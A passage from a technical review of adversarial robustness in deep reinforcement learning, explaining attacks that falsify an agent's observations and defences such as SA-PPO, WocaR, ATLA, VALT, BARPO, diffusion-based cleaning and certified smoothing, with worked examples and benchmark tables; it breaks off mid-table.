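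Exceptional states do little harm if values change smoothly. Suppose that moving from s to any allowed report ŝ changes Q\* by at most c for every action. Then taking the best action for ŝ in state s loses at most 2c compared with the best action for s, and the total loss is at most 2c/(1 − γ). When two actions are nearly tied, choosing the worse one loses little. But at the edge of a cliff, or beside a wall that a driverless car can't locate exactly, a small difference in position can greatly change an action's value.

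The exact condition is even less plausible with continuous actions. The ideal torque for a walking robot usually changes a little whenever its posture changes, so nearly every false report implies a slightly different best action. The smoothness argument may still apply, but the theorem no longer shows that an agent can be made robust without any loss of performance.

The Freeway calculation shows that the condition can fail even in an Atari game. If it had held, the best policy would have earned 0.857 under attack, not 0.817. Kaplowitz and colleagues searched for two starting situations that the adversary could make look alike, so their result doesn't show how common such failures are. Their budget limited the total change to the screen. Spread evenly, the largest allowed change would be about 2.7 brightness levels per pixel, but the adversary could concentrate it on a few pixels, such as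 those that show the cars.

The condition is therefore most plausible in games with a few distinct actions, when the pixel changes are too small to hide any object. It is least plausible when the budget allows errors as large as the differences that matter for the decision, such as a position error as wide as a traffic lane.

Even if the same policy is optimal with and without an attack, training may not find it. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary. The table gives average returns without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks.

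| Task | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Adversarial training, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2D | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training raised the lowest return on every task but reduced nominal performance by 32% to 72%. According to the paper, this is because the strongest adversary creates many mediocre policies that no small change can improve, so gradient methods get stuck. In the paper's two-state example, they get stuck even though the consistency condition holds. Nobody has shown that the condition holds for the four robots, so part of their lost return may be inherent to robustness and impossible to recover through better training.

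## How are policies trained to withstand falsified observations?

The most direct defence is to falsify observations during training. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO on the one-legged Hopper. When tested without an attack, an ordinary agent earned a return of 3,168, an agent attacked during half of its training steps earned only 174, and one attacked at every training step earned 6. On the Atari game BankHeist, a DQN agent trained with altered frames half the time still scored 1,126 on normal frames, but under attack it scored 9, compared with 56 for an agent with no such training.

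Most later methods either add a penalty to the training loss when a false observation within the budget could change the agent's action, or train a separate attacker, as RARL does for physical disturbances. Several of the most robust agents are trained both ways.

### When is the action certain not to change?

To penalise changes of action, an algorithm must estimate how far the network's output can move within the budget. For a linear Q-function this takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent observes two numbers, x and y, and chooses between left and right using

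Q(left) = 3x + y

Q(right) = 2x + 2y

At x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, the agent goes left because Q(left) is 1.7 and Q(right) is 1.4. With a budget of 0.05, the adversary can change Q(left) by at most 0.05 × (3 + 1) = 0.2 and Q(right) by at most 0.05 × (2 + 2) = 0.2.

| | True observation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(left) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Q(right) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Q(left) − Q(right) = x − y | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

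The intervals for left and right overlap, so on their own they don't rule out a change of action. But Q(left) is lowest when both reported numbers are too low, and Q(right) is highest when both are too high, so no single report can produce both extremes. The last row of the table bounds the difference directly and shows that Q(left) exceeds Q(right) by at least 0.2. This calculation guarantees that the action won't change for any budget below 0.15, while the separate intervals guarantee it only below 0.0375.

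A neural network alternates linear layers with simple nonlinear functions, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Interval bound propagation* passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. It is fast, but it ignores how quantities vary together, so the limits can become very wide. *Convex relaxation* encloses each ReLU between straight lines and tracks some of these relationships, which gives tighter limits but takes more computation. An algorithm can also use gradient steps to search for the most harmful falsified observation, but it may find a harmful one and miss a worse one.

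### The SA regulariser

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues turned their bound on lost return into a training method, the SA regulariser, which penalises changes in the agent's action probabilities. For PPO, the penalty for one torque with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ is

½ × max over ŝ in B(s) of [ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) / σ ]²

This is the KL divergence between the agent's action distributions for the true and the false observation. If a false observation can shift the mean by 0.1 and σ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.125. SA-PPO then minimises

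PPO loss + λ × sum of the penalties over the visited states

where λ sets the importance of robustness.

The maximum inside the penalty is hard to find by gradient search. The penalty and its gradient are both zero at ŝ = s, so a search that starts at the true observation never leaves it. Zhang and colleagues tried two solutions. One adds random noise to the search, as in Langevin sampling. The other uses convex relaxation to calculate an upper bound on the penalty and minimises that bound instead.

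For DQN, the agent's action changes only if another action overtakes the best one, a\*. The penalty for a state is therefore

max( highest value over ŝ and a ≠ a\* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ], −c )

where c is a small safety margin. In the linear example, the difference in square brackets is at most −0.2. With c = 0.1, the penalty is already at its minimum of −0.1 and no longer affects training. With a budget of 0.12, right could come within 0.06 of left, so training would widen the gap.

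The 2020 results explain why later work built on this method. On the simulated Humanoid, SA-PPO scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, while ordinary PPO scored 5,271 and 884. The better way of handling the maximum depended on the algorithm. Noisy search produced the more robust PPO agents on all three tasks, whereas convex relaxation produced the most robust Atari agents.

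### Taking the consequences into account

The SA regulariser for PPO treats a harmless change of torque like an equally large one that makes the robot fall. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in 2021 in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, takes the values of the actions into account. It minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss. For DQN, the adversarial loss adds up, over all the actions the agent didn't take,

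(value gap to the chosen action) × (overlap of the two value intervals)

In the linear example, the gap is 0.3 and the overlap is 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, so the product is 0.03. This leaves out a safety margin that RADIAL adds to the overlap. The penalty for confusing two almost equally good actions is therefore small. For PPO, RADIAL uses the network's bounds to calculate how high PPO's own loss could rise within the budget, and minimises that figure.

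These penalties still apply to one decision at a time. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be safer in fog. A policy that reacts smoothly to its observations could still choose the narrow bridge every time.

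WocaR, from Liang and colleagues' 2022 paper *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, addresses this by learning a second value function. Let A(s) be the set of actions that some allowed report could make the agent take in state s. WocaR estimates this set from bounds on the network's output, so it may include a few actions that no report would actually trigger. The worst-case value is

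Q_worst(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′) ]

Suppose that on the narrow bridge, walking straight is worth 10 and stepping sideways is worth 0. If no allowed report can make the agent step sideways, the worst-case value of being on the bridge is 10. Otherwise it is 0, and the agent learns to take the wide bridge. WocaR trains the policy on a mixture of the ordinary and worst-case values. It also increases the penalty for changing actions in states where the best action is worth much more than the worst. It needs no extra steps in the environment, because it learns both value functions from the same experience.

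CAR-DQN comes from the 2024 paper that proposed the consistency assumption. Because robustness under that assumption requires a small error everywhere, CAR-DQN concentrates on the largest errors. For each recorded step from s to s′, it calculates

error = max over ŝ in B(s) of | r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |

It then takes a weighted average over a batch of recorded steps, with weights proportional to exp(error/τ). Errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 2 have an ordinary average of 0.73, but with τ = 0.5 the weighted average is 1.92. Using only the largest error would be closer to the theory, but each update would use only one step from the batch.

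### Training against a learned attacker

ATLA, short for "alternating training with learned adversaries", comes from the 2021 paper in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained attackers with PPO. Its loop resembles RARL's:

1. Hold the agent fixed. The attacker observes the true state, chooses a report within the budget and receives the negative of the agent's reward.
2. Hold the attacker fixed. The agent learns from the falsified observations.
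3. Return to step 1.

Memory can help the agent in step 2, and researchers often add the SA regulariser as well. The main drawback is that the attacker and the agent each need their own experience, which roughly doubles the number of environment steps.

The attacker's task also becomes harder as observations grow. The attacker must choose 111 numbers at every step for the four-legged Ant, and thousands for an Atari screen. PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues' 2022 paper *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, divides this task in two. A learned policy chooses the direction in which to push the agent's action, which for Ant consists of only eight torques. A gradient calculation then searches for the allowed false observation that pushes the action furthest in that direction.

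PA-ATLA uses PA-AD as the attacker in ATLA's training loop. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, PA-ATLA's agent had a lowest return of 2,700 on Ant, compared with 2,408 for ATLA's. ATLA's agent had the higher lowest return on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, where observations contain only 11 or 17 numbers. These results are consistent with PA-AD helping mainly when observations are large, but each figure comes from a single trained agent.

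GRAD, from *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang et al., 2024), addresses attackers that can change their falsification only gradually. If the budget is 0.05 and the error can change by at most 0.01 per step, the attacker needs ten steps to move from +0.05 to −0.05. A miscalibrated sensor's error behaves more like this than like one that jumps at every step. An agent that could withstand every attack within the budget would also withstand these gradual ones, but few of the attacks it trains against are likely to push steadily in one direction.

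GRAD keeps a population of agents and a population of attackers. It tests every agent against every attacker and calculates the equilibrium of the resulting game, in which each side picks among its policies at random. Suppose the returns are as follows.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 8 |

At equilibrium, the attackers are used equally often, agent 1 is used a third of the time, and the average return is 6. GRAD then trains a new agent against this mixture of attackers and a new attacker against this mixture of agents, adds both to the populations and recalculates the equilibrium. If the new agent can't earn more than 6 and the new attacker can't push the return below 6, the procedure has found an approximate equilibrium. This conclusion depends on how well the new agent and attacker were trained, since a poorly trained attacker could miss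 weaknesses in the existing agents.

### Choosing a policy during use

An agent trained to withstand the strongest attack may be needlessly cautious when attacks are mild or absent. PROTECTED, a method from Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, trains several policies in advance and chooses among them during use.

Suppose a fast policy earns 5,000 without an attack and 300 under one, a careful policy earns 3,500 and 2,500, and a slow policy earns 3,000 and 2,400. The slow policy is worse than the careful one in both cases, so it can be dropped. The fast and careful policies are *non-dominated*, since each is better than the other in one case. During training, PROTECTED searches for a small set of non-dominated policies, adding each new one to cover attacks that the existing set handles badly.

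During use, the agent picks one policy per episode and gradually favours those that have earned more. This is a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machines a gambler must try in order to find the best one. Standard bandit algorithms guarantee that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best single policy in the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K episodes. In the example, an agent that always used the careful policy would lose 1,500 points in every episode without an attack, whereas an agent that could choose would lose points mainly in the early episodes.

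The approach depends on having many episodes and a measurable return for each. It is less suitable for a robot that must not fall even once, because the agent may need several bad episodes to detect an attack.

### Calculating the attacker from the agent's own values

PPO learns only from recent experience and then discards it. *Off-policy* algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) store old experience and reuse it, so they usually need far fewer steps. But they work poorly with ATLA because its attacker learns from the behaviour of a fixed agent, while an off-policy agent changes constantly.

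Nakanishi and colleagues solved this problem in June 2025 with a method called VALT, in which the attacker needs no experience of its own. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker's value function is the agent's with the opposite sign. If the true state is s and the attacker reports ŝ, the expected return is

V(s, ŝ) = sum over a of π(a | ŝ) × Q(s, a)

The agent already estimates Q, so the algorithm can calculate how harmful each falsified observation would be without trying it in the environment. Nakanishi and colleagues call this symmetric policy evaluation.

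VALT's attacker doesn't always choose the most harmful report. In one version, VALT-SOFT, it chooses at random, with

probability of ŝ proportional to p(ŝ | s) × exp( −V(s, ŝ)/α )

where p gives every allowed report the same probability. This has the same form as the worst distribution in a KL uncertainty set. If three reports would lead to returns of 10, 8 and 2 and α is 4, the attacker chooses them with probabilities of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The expected return is 3.8, between the average of 6.7 and the minimum of 2. In the other version, VALT-EPS, the attacker sometimes uses the most harmful report that a gradient search can find, and otherwise a random one. Nakanishi and colleagues proved that for a fixed agent policy, repeated value updates converge in both versions. The proof doesn't cover the errors of neural networks.

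The agent also needs a suitable mix of stored experience. Collecting half of it with false observations and half with true ones generally worked well. On the Ant task, collecting all of it with false observations made VALT-SOFT so pessimistic that training failed.

For comparison, Nakanishi and colleagues trained a SAC agent in alternation with a separate PPO attacker. On HalfCheetah, the lowest return under attack was 1,823 after 6 million training steps, compared with 4,647 after 1 million steps for VALT-EPS. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of finding the exact equilibrium, which requires a careful balance between the two learners, whereas a partly random attacker makes training more stable.

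### How do the methods compare?

The table covers HalfCheetah, with a budget of 0.15, and BankHeist, with a budget of 1/255 per pixel. It includes BARPO, which Li and colleagues proposed in December 2025 in their study of optimality and robustness. The BankHeist results are historical, from 2020.

| Task and source | Method | Nominal return | Return under strongest attack reported | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
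| HalfCheetah, Nakanishi and colleagues | PPO | 5,917 | −128 | 5 million steps |
| | SA-PPO | 5,613 | 2,839 | 5 million steps |
| | WocaR-PPO | 4,388 | 1,566 | 2 million steps |
| | ATLA with SA regulariser | 5,082 | 3,504 | 10 million steps |
| | PA-ATLA with SA regulariser | 5,137 | 3,235 | 10 million steps |
| | SAC | 10,985 | −51 | 1 million steps |
| | SAC with SA regulariser | 6,350 | 2,026 | 1 million steps |
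| | VALT-EPS with SA regulariser | 6,027 | 4,647 | 1 million steps |
| HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues | PPO | 5,048 | −213 | About 1 hour |
| | SA-PPO | 4,780 | 1,443 | 2 million steps |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 4,739 | 1,327 | 4 million steps |
| | WocaR-PPO | 4,723 | 2,270 | 2 million steps |
| | BARPO | 4,837 | 3,181 | 2 million steps, about 2 hours |
| BankHeist, Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | DQN | 1,308 | 56 | 6 million frames |
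| | SA-DQN, gradient search | 1,245 | 1,006 | 6 million frames |

On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS had the highest return under attack and needed the fewest steps. The order of the older methods is much less certain. Nakanishi and colleagues found that SA-PPO clearly beat WocaR-PPO, while Li and colleagues found the reverse. The two groups trained SA-PPO for different numbers of steps, and both report a single representative agent per method. The standard deviation across one agent's episodes often exceeded 1,000 points.

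VALT didn't have the best result in every environment. On Walker2D, SAC with the simple SA regulariser had a lowest return of 5,180, compared with 4,981 for VALT-SOFT and 3,442 for VALT-EPS. On Ant, the lowest return was 3,196 for SA-PPO and 2,757 for VALT-SOFT, although SA-PPO took 10 million steps and VALT-SOFT only 3 million.

The underlying algorithm can matter more than the defence. On Hopper, undefended SAC kept a return of at least 2,979 under every attack, while the best defended PPO agent fell to 1,806. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest a link between SAC's robustness and Eysenbach and Levine's result on rewarding unpredictable actions, but that result doesn't cover false observations. On HalfCheetah and Ant, however, undefended SAC was extremely fragile.

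All these tests used attacks within the same budget as in training. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) tested a different kind of attack on a simulated drone that had to reach a target among moving obstacles. During training, they altered the drone's observations with increasingly strong gradient-based attacks. At each stage, they also kept the distribution of the agent's Bellman errors (the differences between the two sides of the Bellman equation) close to that of the previous stage.

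They then tested the drone with false satellite-navigation signals, which it had never encountered. Under one fixed type of false signal, it completed 99–100% of its missions, while a drone using the best earlier robust method completed 20–24%. An agent with no defence did better than those using the earlier robust methods, though much worse than the one using the new method. Training an agent against one kind of false observation can therefore make it more vulnerable to another.

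### Must robustness cost nominal performance?

Li and colleagues use a two-state example to show how training against the strongest attacker can stop at a poor policy. They attribute the large losses of nominal performance on the four robots to this problem. The names below are added for illustration.

In the valley, climbing costs 0.45 points and leads to the summit 30% of the time. Waiting costs 0.1 and leads there 1% of the time. At the summit, the agent earns 0.5 points whatever it does, but climbing keeps it there 80% of the time and waiting only 1%. The attacker may report either place. With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either place, the policies have these values without an attack:

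| In the valley | At the summit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | Climb | 1.03 |
| Wait | Climb | 0.22 |
| Wait | Wait | −0.65 |
| Climb | Wait | −2.09 |

Always climbing is the best policy, and false reports can't hurt it because it ignores them. Suppose training starts instead with an agent that always waits. Without an attacker, the agent can first learn to climb at the summit, which raises the value to 0.22, and then to climb in the valley as well. With an attacker, the intermediate policy has a value of −2.09, because the attacker swaps the reports and the agent climbs in the valley and waits at the summit. Even a small step away from always waiting lowers the worst-case return, so gradient training doesn't move away from the starting policy. In this example, about a third of all starting policies lead to a poor policy of this kind.

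BARPO uses a less damaging attacker. It searches for the report that changes the agent's action probabilities most, which is not necessarily the report that lowers the return most. It then minimises

PPO loss on true observations + λ × PPO loss on false observations

If an action turned out better than expected, BARPO makes the agent more likely to take it after both the true observation and the false one. The SA regulariser used in SA-PPO searches for the same kind of false observation but only penalises the agent for responding differently to the two. This difference affected the results most on Walker2D, where the strongest attack reduced SA-PPO's return to 997 and BARPO's to 2,699. Without an attack, their returns were similar, at 4,875 and 4,732.

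Compared with ordinary PPO, BARPO's nominal return was 20% higher on Hopper, 2% higher on Walker2D, 4% lower on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant. Most of the nominal return lost by training against the strongest attacker was therefore avoidable. On Humanoid, training against the strongest attacker gave a nominal return of 551, compared with 5,227 for PPO and 6,615 for BARPO. The Humanoid tests included no learned attackers, so they provide little evidence about worst-case performance on that task.

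A trade-off remains within BARPO itself. Li and colleagues varied the weight λ on false observations:

| λ | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, strongest attack | Ant, no attack | Ant, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,133 | 749 | 5,596 | 439 |
| 0.3 | 4,837 | 3,181 | 5,557 | 1,413 |
| 1 | 3,843 | 3,436 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

On HalfCheetah, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered nominal return by 296 points and raised return under attack by 2,432. Raising it further to 1 lowered nominal return by another 994 points and raised return under attack by only 255. On Ant, the added robustness at λ = 1 was still worth the loss in nominal return for anyone who expects frequent attacks.

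At the chosen settings, the strongest attack still removed between 34% and 64% of the BARPO agents' nominal return on the four main tasks. How much of that loss is unavoidable depends on whether the consistency assumption holds for these robots.

HalfCheetah appears to be the hardest case in the off-policy results. On Hopper, Walker2D and Ant, at least one version of VALT matched or exceeded plain SAC's nominal return. On HalfCheetah, plain SAC earned 10,985, and no defended SAC agent earned more than 7,487. Running that fast may require more accurate observations than the perturbation budget allows, or the defended agents may have failed to find a fast and robust gait. Comparing defended SAC agents only with PPO would hide this drop, because a defended SAC agent that runs at little more than half of plain SAC's speed still matches an ordinary PPO agent.

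## Do these defences survive stronger attacks, and can any be guaranteed?

Several defended policies looked robust until somebody built a better attacker.

### The same policies under better attacks

The SA-PPO policies of Zhang and colleagues show this clearly, because two papers attacked the same four policies with the same perturbation budgets. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) added PA-AD, the attack in the last row.

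| Attack | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,705 | 4,487 | 3,632 | 4,292 |
| Gradient of the value estimate | 3,789 | 4,875 | 3,589 | 4,805 |
| Random noise | 2,710 | 4,867 | 3,619 | 4,986 |
| Largest change of action | 2,652 | 3,668 | 3,624 | 4,662 |
| Robust Sarsa | 1,130 | 3,808 | 3,283 | 3,412 |
| Attacker trained with PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
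| PA-AD | 856 | 1,042 | 2,512 | −1,296 |

The gradient attack looks for an observation that makes the policy choose an action with a low estimated value. On three of the four tasks, the policy earned more under this attack than with no attack, so an evaluator who used only this attack would have called the Ant policy immune. Robust Sarsa works similarly but first trains a more reliable value function. Only the last two attackers learn from whole episodes.

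Learning from whole episodes helps an attacker because the most harmful action may not be the one with the lowest estimated value. Suppose an agent reaches a junction where the best road is worth 10, a side road is worth 4, and a third road is worth 8 but runs past a pit. A short-sighted attacker steers the agent onto the side road, which reduces its return by 6. An attacker that plans ahead steers it onto the third road, because one more false observation beside the pit will reduce the return to 0. The agent's value function rates that road at 8 only because the estimate is for an agent that sees the pit.

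An attacker trained on whole episodes can still be weak if its task is too hard to learn. In Pong, with changes of at most 0.0002 per pixel, an attacker that had to choose how to change every pixel left an undefended DQN agent with a score of 20 out of a possible 21. A one-step gradient attack reduced the score to −10, and PA-AD, which only has to learn which action to aim for, reduced it to −21.

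Training against one strong attacker doesn't guarantee robustness to another. On Ant, the ATLA policy scored 3,765 points against the kind of attacker it was trained against but only 220 against PA-AD. On Hopper, the policy trained against PA-AD scored 2,521 points against PA-AD and 1,529 against the attacker trained with PPO.

### Contrast, blur and tilted cameras

All these attacks stay within a limit on how much each number may change. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that this limit leaves out many changes that an agent is likely to meet. For example, if a camera's settings multiply every pixel's brightness by 0.9 and add 20, the picture still looks much the same to a person, but a pixel at 100 becomes 110. A limit of 1/255 would let that pixel rise only to 101.

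Korkmaz applied such changes, which require no knowledge of the agent, to every frame of five Atari games and compared them with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the agent's action. In Pong, BankHeist and Riverraid, changing the contrast, blurring the picture, rotating it by a few degrees and shifting it by a pixel or two each removed more than 90% of the score, about as much as Carlini–Wagner. In James Bond, the contrast change removed 91%, a one-pixel shift 87% and Carlini–Wagner only 45%. The contrast change in James Bond was also much smaller on a standard measure of how different two pictures look to people, at 0.011 compared with 0.262 for Carlini–Wagner.

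Korkmaz also reports that adversarially trained agents are more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several natural changes. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found only partial support for this claim in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, which compared SA-DQN with ordinary DQN on Pong and Freeway under four of Korkmaz's changes. SA-DQN did better in five of the eight comparisons, worse in two and equally well in one. But in Pong it lost almost every point when the picture was blurred, rotated or shifted. Training against small changes therefore failed to protect agents against most natural ones, though it didn't consistently make them more vulnerable.

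Korkmaz chose the strength of each change separately for each game, with rotations from 1.4 to 5 degrees, so the results show that harmful natural changes exist but not how often an agent would meet one. Sun, Liu and colleagues also point out that people can easily notice the larger rotations and shifts.

### Cleaning the observation

Another kind of defence repairs the observation before the agent acts on it. DMBP, which Yang and Xu introduced in 2024, uses a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to generate realistic data by removing noise in small steps. The model estimates the true state from the latest observation and the recent history.

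*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) describes an agent that keeps a *belief*, a set of states that could be the true one, and chooses the action with the best worst case over that set. Suppose a car's belief contains an empty crossing and one with a pedestrian. Driving on is worth 10 in the first case and −50 in the second, while braking is worth 6 and 5. The agent brakes because a worst case of 5 is better than one of −50, even if the latest picture shows an empty crossing. The version for Atari games, DP-DQN, combines this cautious policy with a diffusion model.

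These defences do well against pixel noise. In Freeway, an undefended agent scores 34 without an attack. Under PA-AD, DP-DQN scored 30.8 with a budget of 1/255 and 29.0 with a budget of 15/255. DMBP also handles most of Korkmaz's changes. In Pong, it scored between 14.6 and 20 under contrast changes, blur, small rotations and small shifts, while ordinary DQN scored −20 or −21.

This is because noise, blur and rotation don't change what the picture shows. The ball in Pong is still in the same place relative to the paddles, so a good enough model can recover the original frame.

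### Plausible pictures with a false meaning

In November 2025, Sun, Liu and colleagues published SHIFT, an attack that changes the meaning instead. It can remove a pedestrian from a driver's view or move the ball in Pong. It also uses a diffusion model, which learns from normal play to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During the attack, the model starts from noise and produces a false frame in five steps. At each step, the attacker makes two adjustments:

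1. It changes the frame so that the agent will choose an action with a low value in the true state.
2. It makes the frame more realistic, using a second network that has learned to reproduce normal frames and reproduces strange ones badly.

SHIFT-O bases each false frame on the true history, so most of the scene stays correct. SHIFT-I bases it on the false frames the agent has already received, so together they show a consistent but false sequence of events. They may show, for example, that the agent's car has already passed the crossing.

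The table gives average scores over ten runs with an attack at every step. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN agent scores 21 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in the driving simulator AirSim.

| Defence | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DQN) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
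| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

SHIFT defeated every defence in Pong and seriously damaged all of them in the other two environments. DP-DQN and DMBP did best against SHIFT-O, but relying on history gave them little protection when the history was also false. In Freeway, DP-DQN did worse under SHIFT-I than an agent with no defence.

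No training method could fully solve this problem. If the attacker may show any plausible scene, the agent may be unable to tell from its observation which action is right, as in the two-state example where the adversary always reports the wrong state. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN train against small pixel changes, so their failure here doesn't contradict their results against such changes. The failure of DP-DQN and DMBP is more informative, since they were designed to recover the truth from badly corrupted observations.

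The attack also has weaknesses. The attacker needs the true state at every moment and full knowledge of the agent and its defence. Generating a frame takes about 0.2 seconds, too slow for an agent that makes more than five decisions a second. Sun, Liu and colleagues describe three conflicting aims, of which existing attacks achieve at most two: changing the scene's meaning, fitting the agent's history and staying close to the truth. SHIFT-O makes objects vanish abruptly, and a single trustworthy frame would expose SHIFT-I.

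Either version may be hard to detect. Two detectors that look for unusual jumps between frames missed both. A third, built to recognise images made by diffusion models, caught 98% of ordinary generated frames in Pong but only 3–4% of SHIFT's. It had not been trained on SHIFT's frames, so a defender who adapted it might do better.

### Changing the environment itself

An attacker can also disrupt an agent without falsifying its observations. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, used Overcooked, a game in which one policy controls two cooks who make and serve soup. Before the game starts, the attacker can make up to three changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The agent observes the altered kitchen correctly, and the cooks could have made every change themselves.

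The attacker chooses the changes by using gradients to estimate how much each extra object would reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions. Wang and Liu's defence, called BAT, trains the agent in altered kitchens. Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail there because an agent that never serves soup gets no reward to learn from. BAT therefore starts with supervised learning, which teaches the agent to act in the altered kitchen roughly as it would in the original one, before switching to reinforcement learning. The table gives averages calculated from Wang and Liu's scores for six kitchens.

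| Training | Original kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Self-play from varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT after self-play | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random changes alone removed almost 90% of the self-play agent's score, so most of the weakness comes from unfamiliar situations rather than clever attacks. RADIAL, which trains against small changes to the observation, helped only slightly and reduced the score in the original kitchen by a third. Just varying the starting kitchen gave most of the benefit and beat BAT under attack in two of the six kitchens. Wang and Liu tested only this two-dimensional game.

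### Guaranteeing a single decision

A stronger attack can always lower an agent's measured worst-case performance. A *certificate* avoids this by proving a minimum performance that holds against every attack within the budget.

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, certify the value of each action. Their agent calculates a lower bound on each action's Q-value across all the true states that could have produced the observation, then takes the action with the highest bound.

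Suppose a car receives the reading x = 0.25, which may be wrong by 0.1. Its network contains one ReLU unit, h = max(0, x − 0.2), and calculates

Q(overtake) = 10 − 40h

Q(follow) = 7 − 5h

The true x lies between 0.15 and 0.35, so h lies between 0 and 0.15. In a larger network, the method uses convex relaxation to carry such bounds through to the output.

| Action | Q at the reading | Guaranteed Q |
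|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 8 | 4 |
| Follow | 6.75 | 6.25 |

The certified agent follows instead of overtaking as an ordinary agent does. The calculation needs no sampling, but if the reading is correct, following earns 1.25 points less than overtaking by the network's estimate.

The guarantee covers only the network's estimate of Q for the current decision. That estimate may be inaccurate, and it doesn't account for false observations later in the episode. The method also needs a finite set of actions, as does its successor, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020).

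*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies actions by *smoothing*. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times and averages the resulting Q values. The average can't change abruptly, because two nearby observations produce mostly the same noisy copies. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the best action can't change unless the observation moves by more than

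(σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(Q₁) − Φ⁻¹(Q₂) ]

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.1 and averages of 0.8 and 0.5, the limit is 0.042. It applies to the square root of the sum of squared changes, so for the walking robot it covers a change of 0.01 in each of the 17 numbers at once.

### Guaranteeing a whole episode

CROP has two ways to extend the guarantee to the return. The first, *local smoothing*, finds every action that an attack could trigger in the present state, follows each one to the next state and repeats the process to build a tree. The lowest return on any branch is the guaranteed minimum. This works when the environment always responds to an action in the same way, but the tree can grow very quickly, reaching about a million branches after twenty decisions with two possible actions each.

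The other way, *global smoothing*, adds noise to every observation and treats the whole episode as one random outcome. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) also takes this approach. Suppose the noisy agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks. If an attacker changes the observations by a total distance of at most ε, the agent still succeeds with probability at least

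Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

For a single observation, this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The attacker shifts the centre of the noise by ε, and in the worst case, success depends only on how far the noisy observation lies in that direction. In an episode, the attacker can also adapt to what has happened so far. Kumar and colleagues proved that this gives no advantage beyond a worst case in which the attacker uses the entire budget on one number in the first observation, so the formula holds for the whole episode. Applying it to each possible level of return gives a bound on the average return.

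For an agent that succeeds in 95% of noisy episodes, the guarantee falls as follows.

| Total change ε | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
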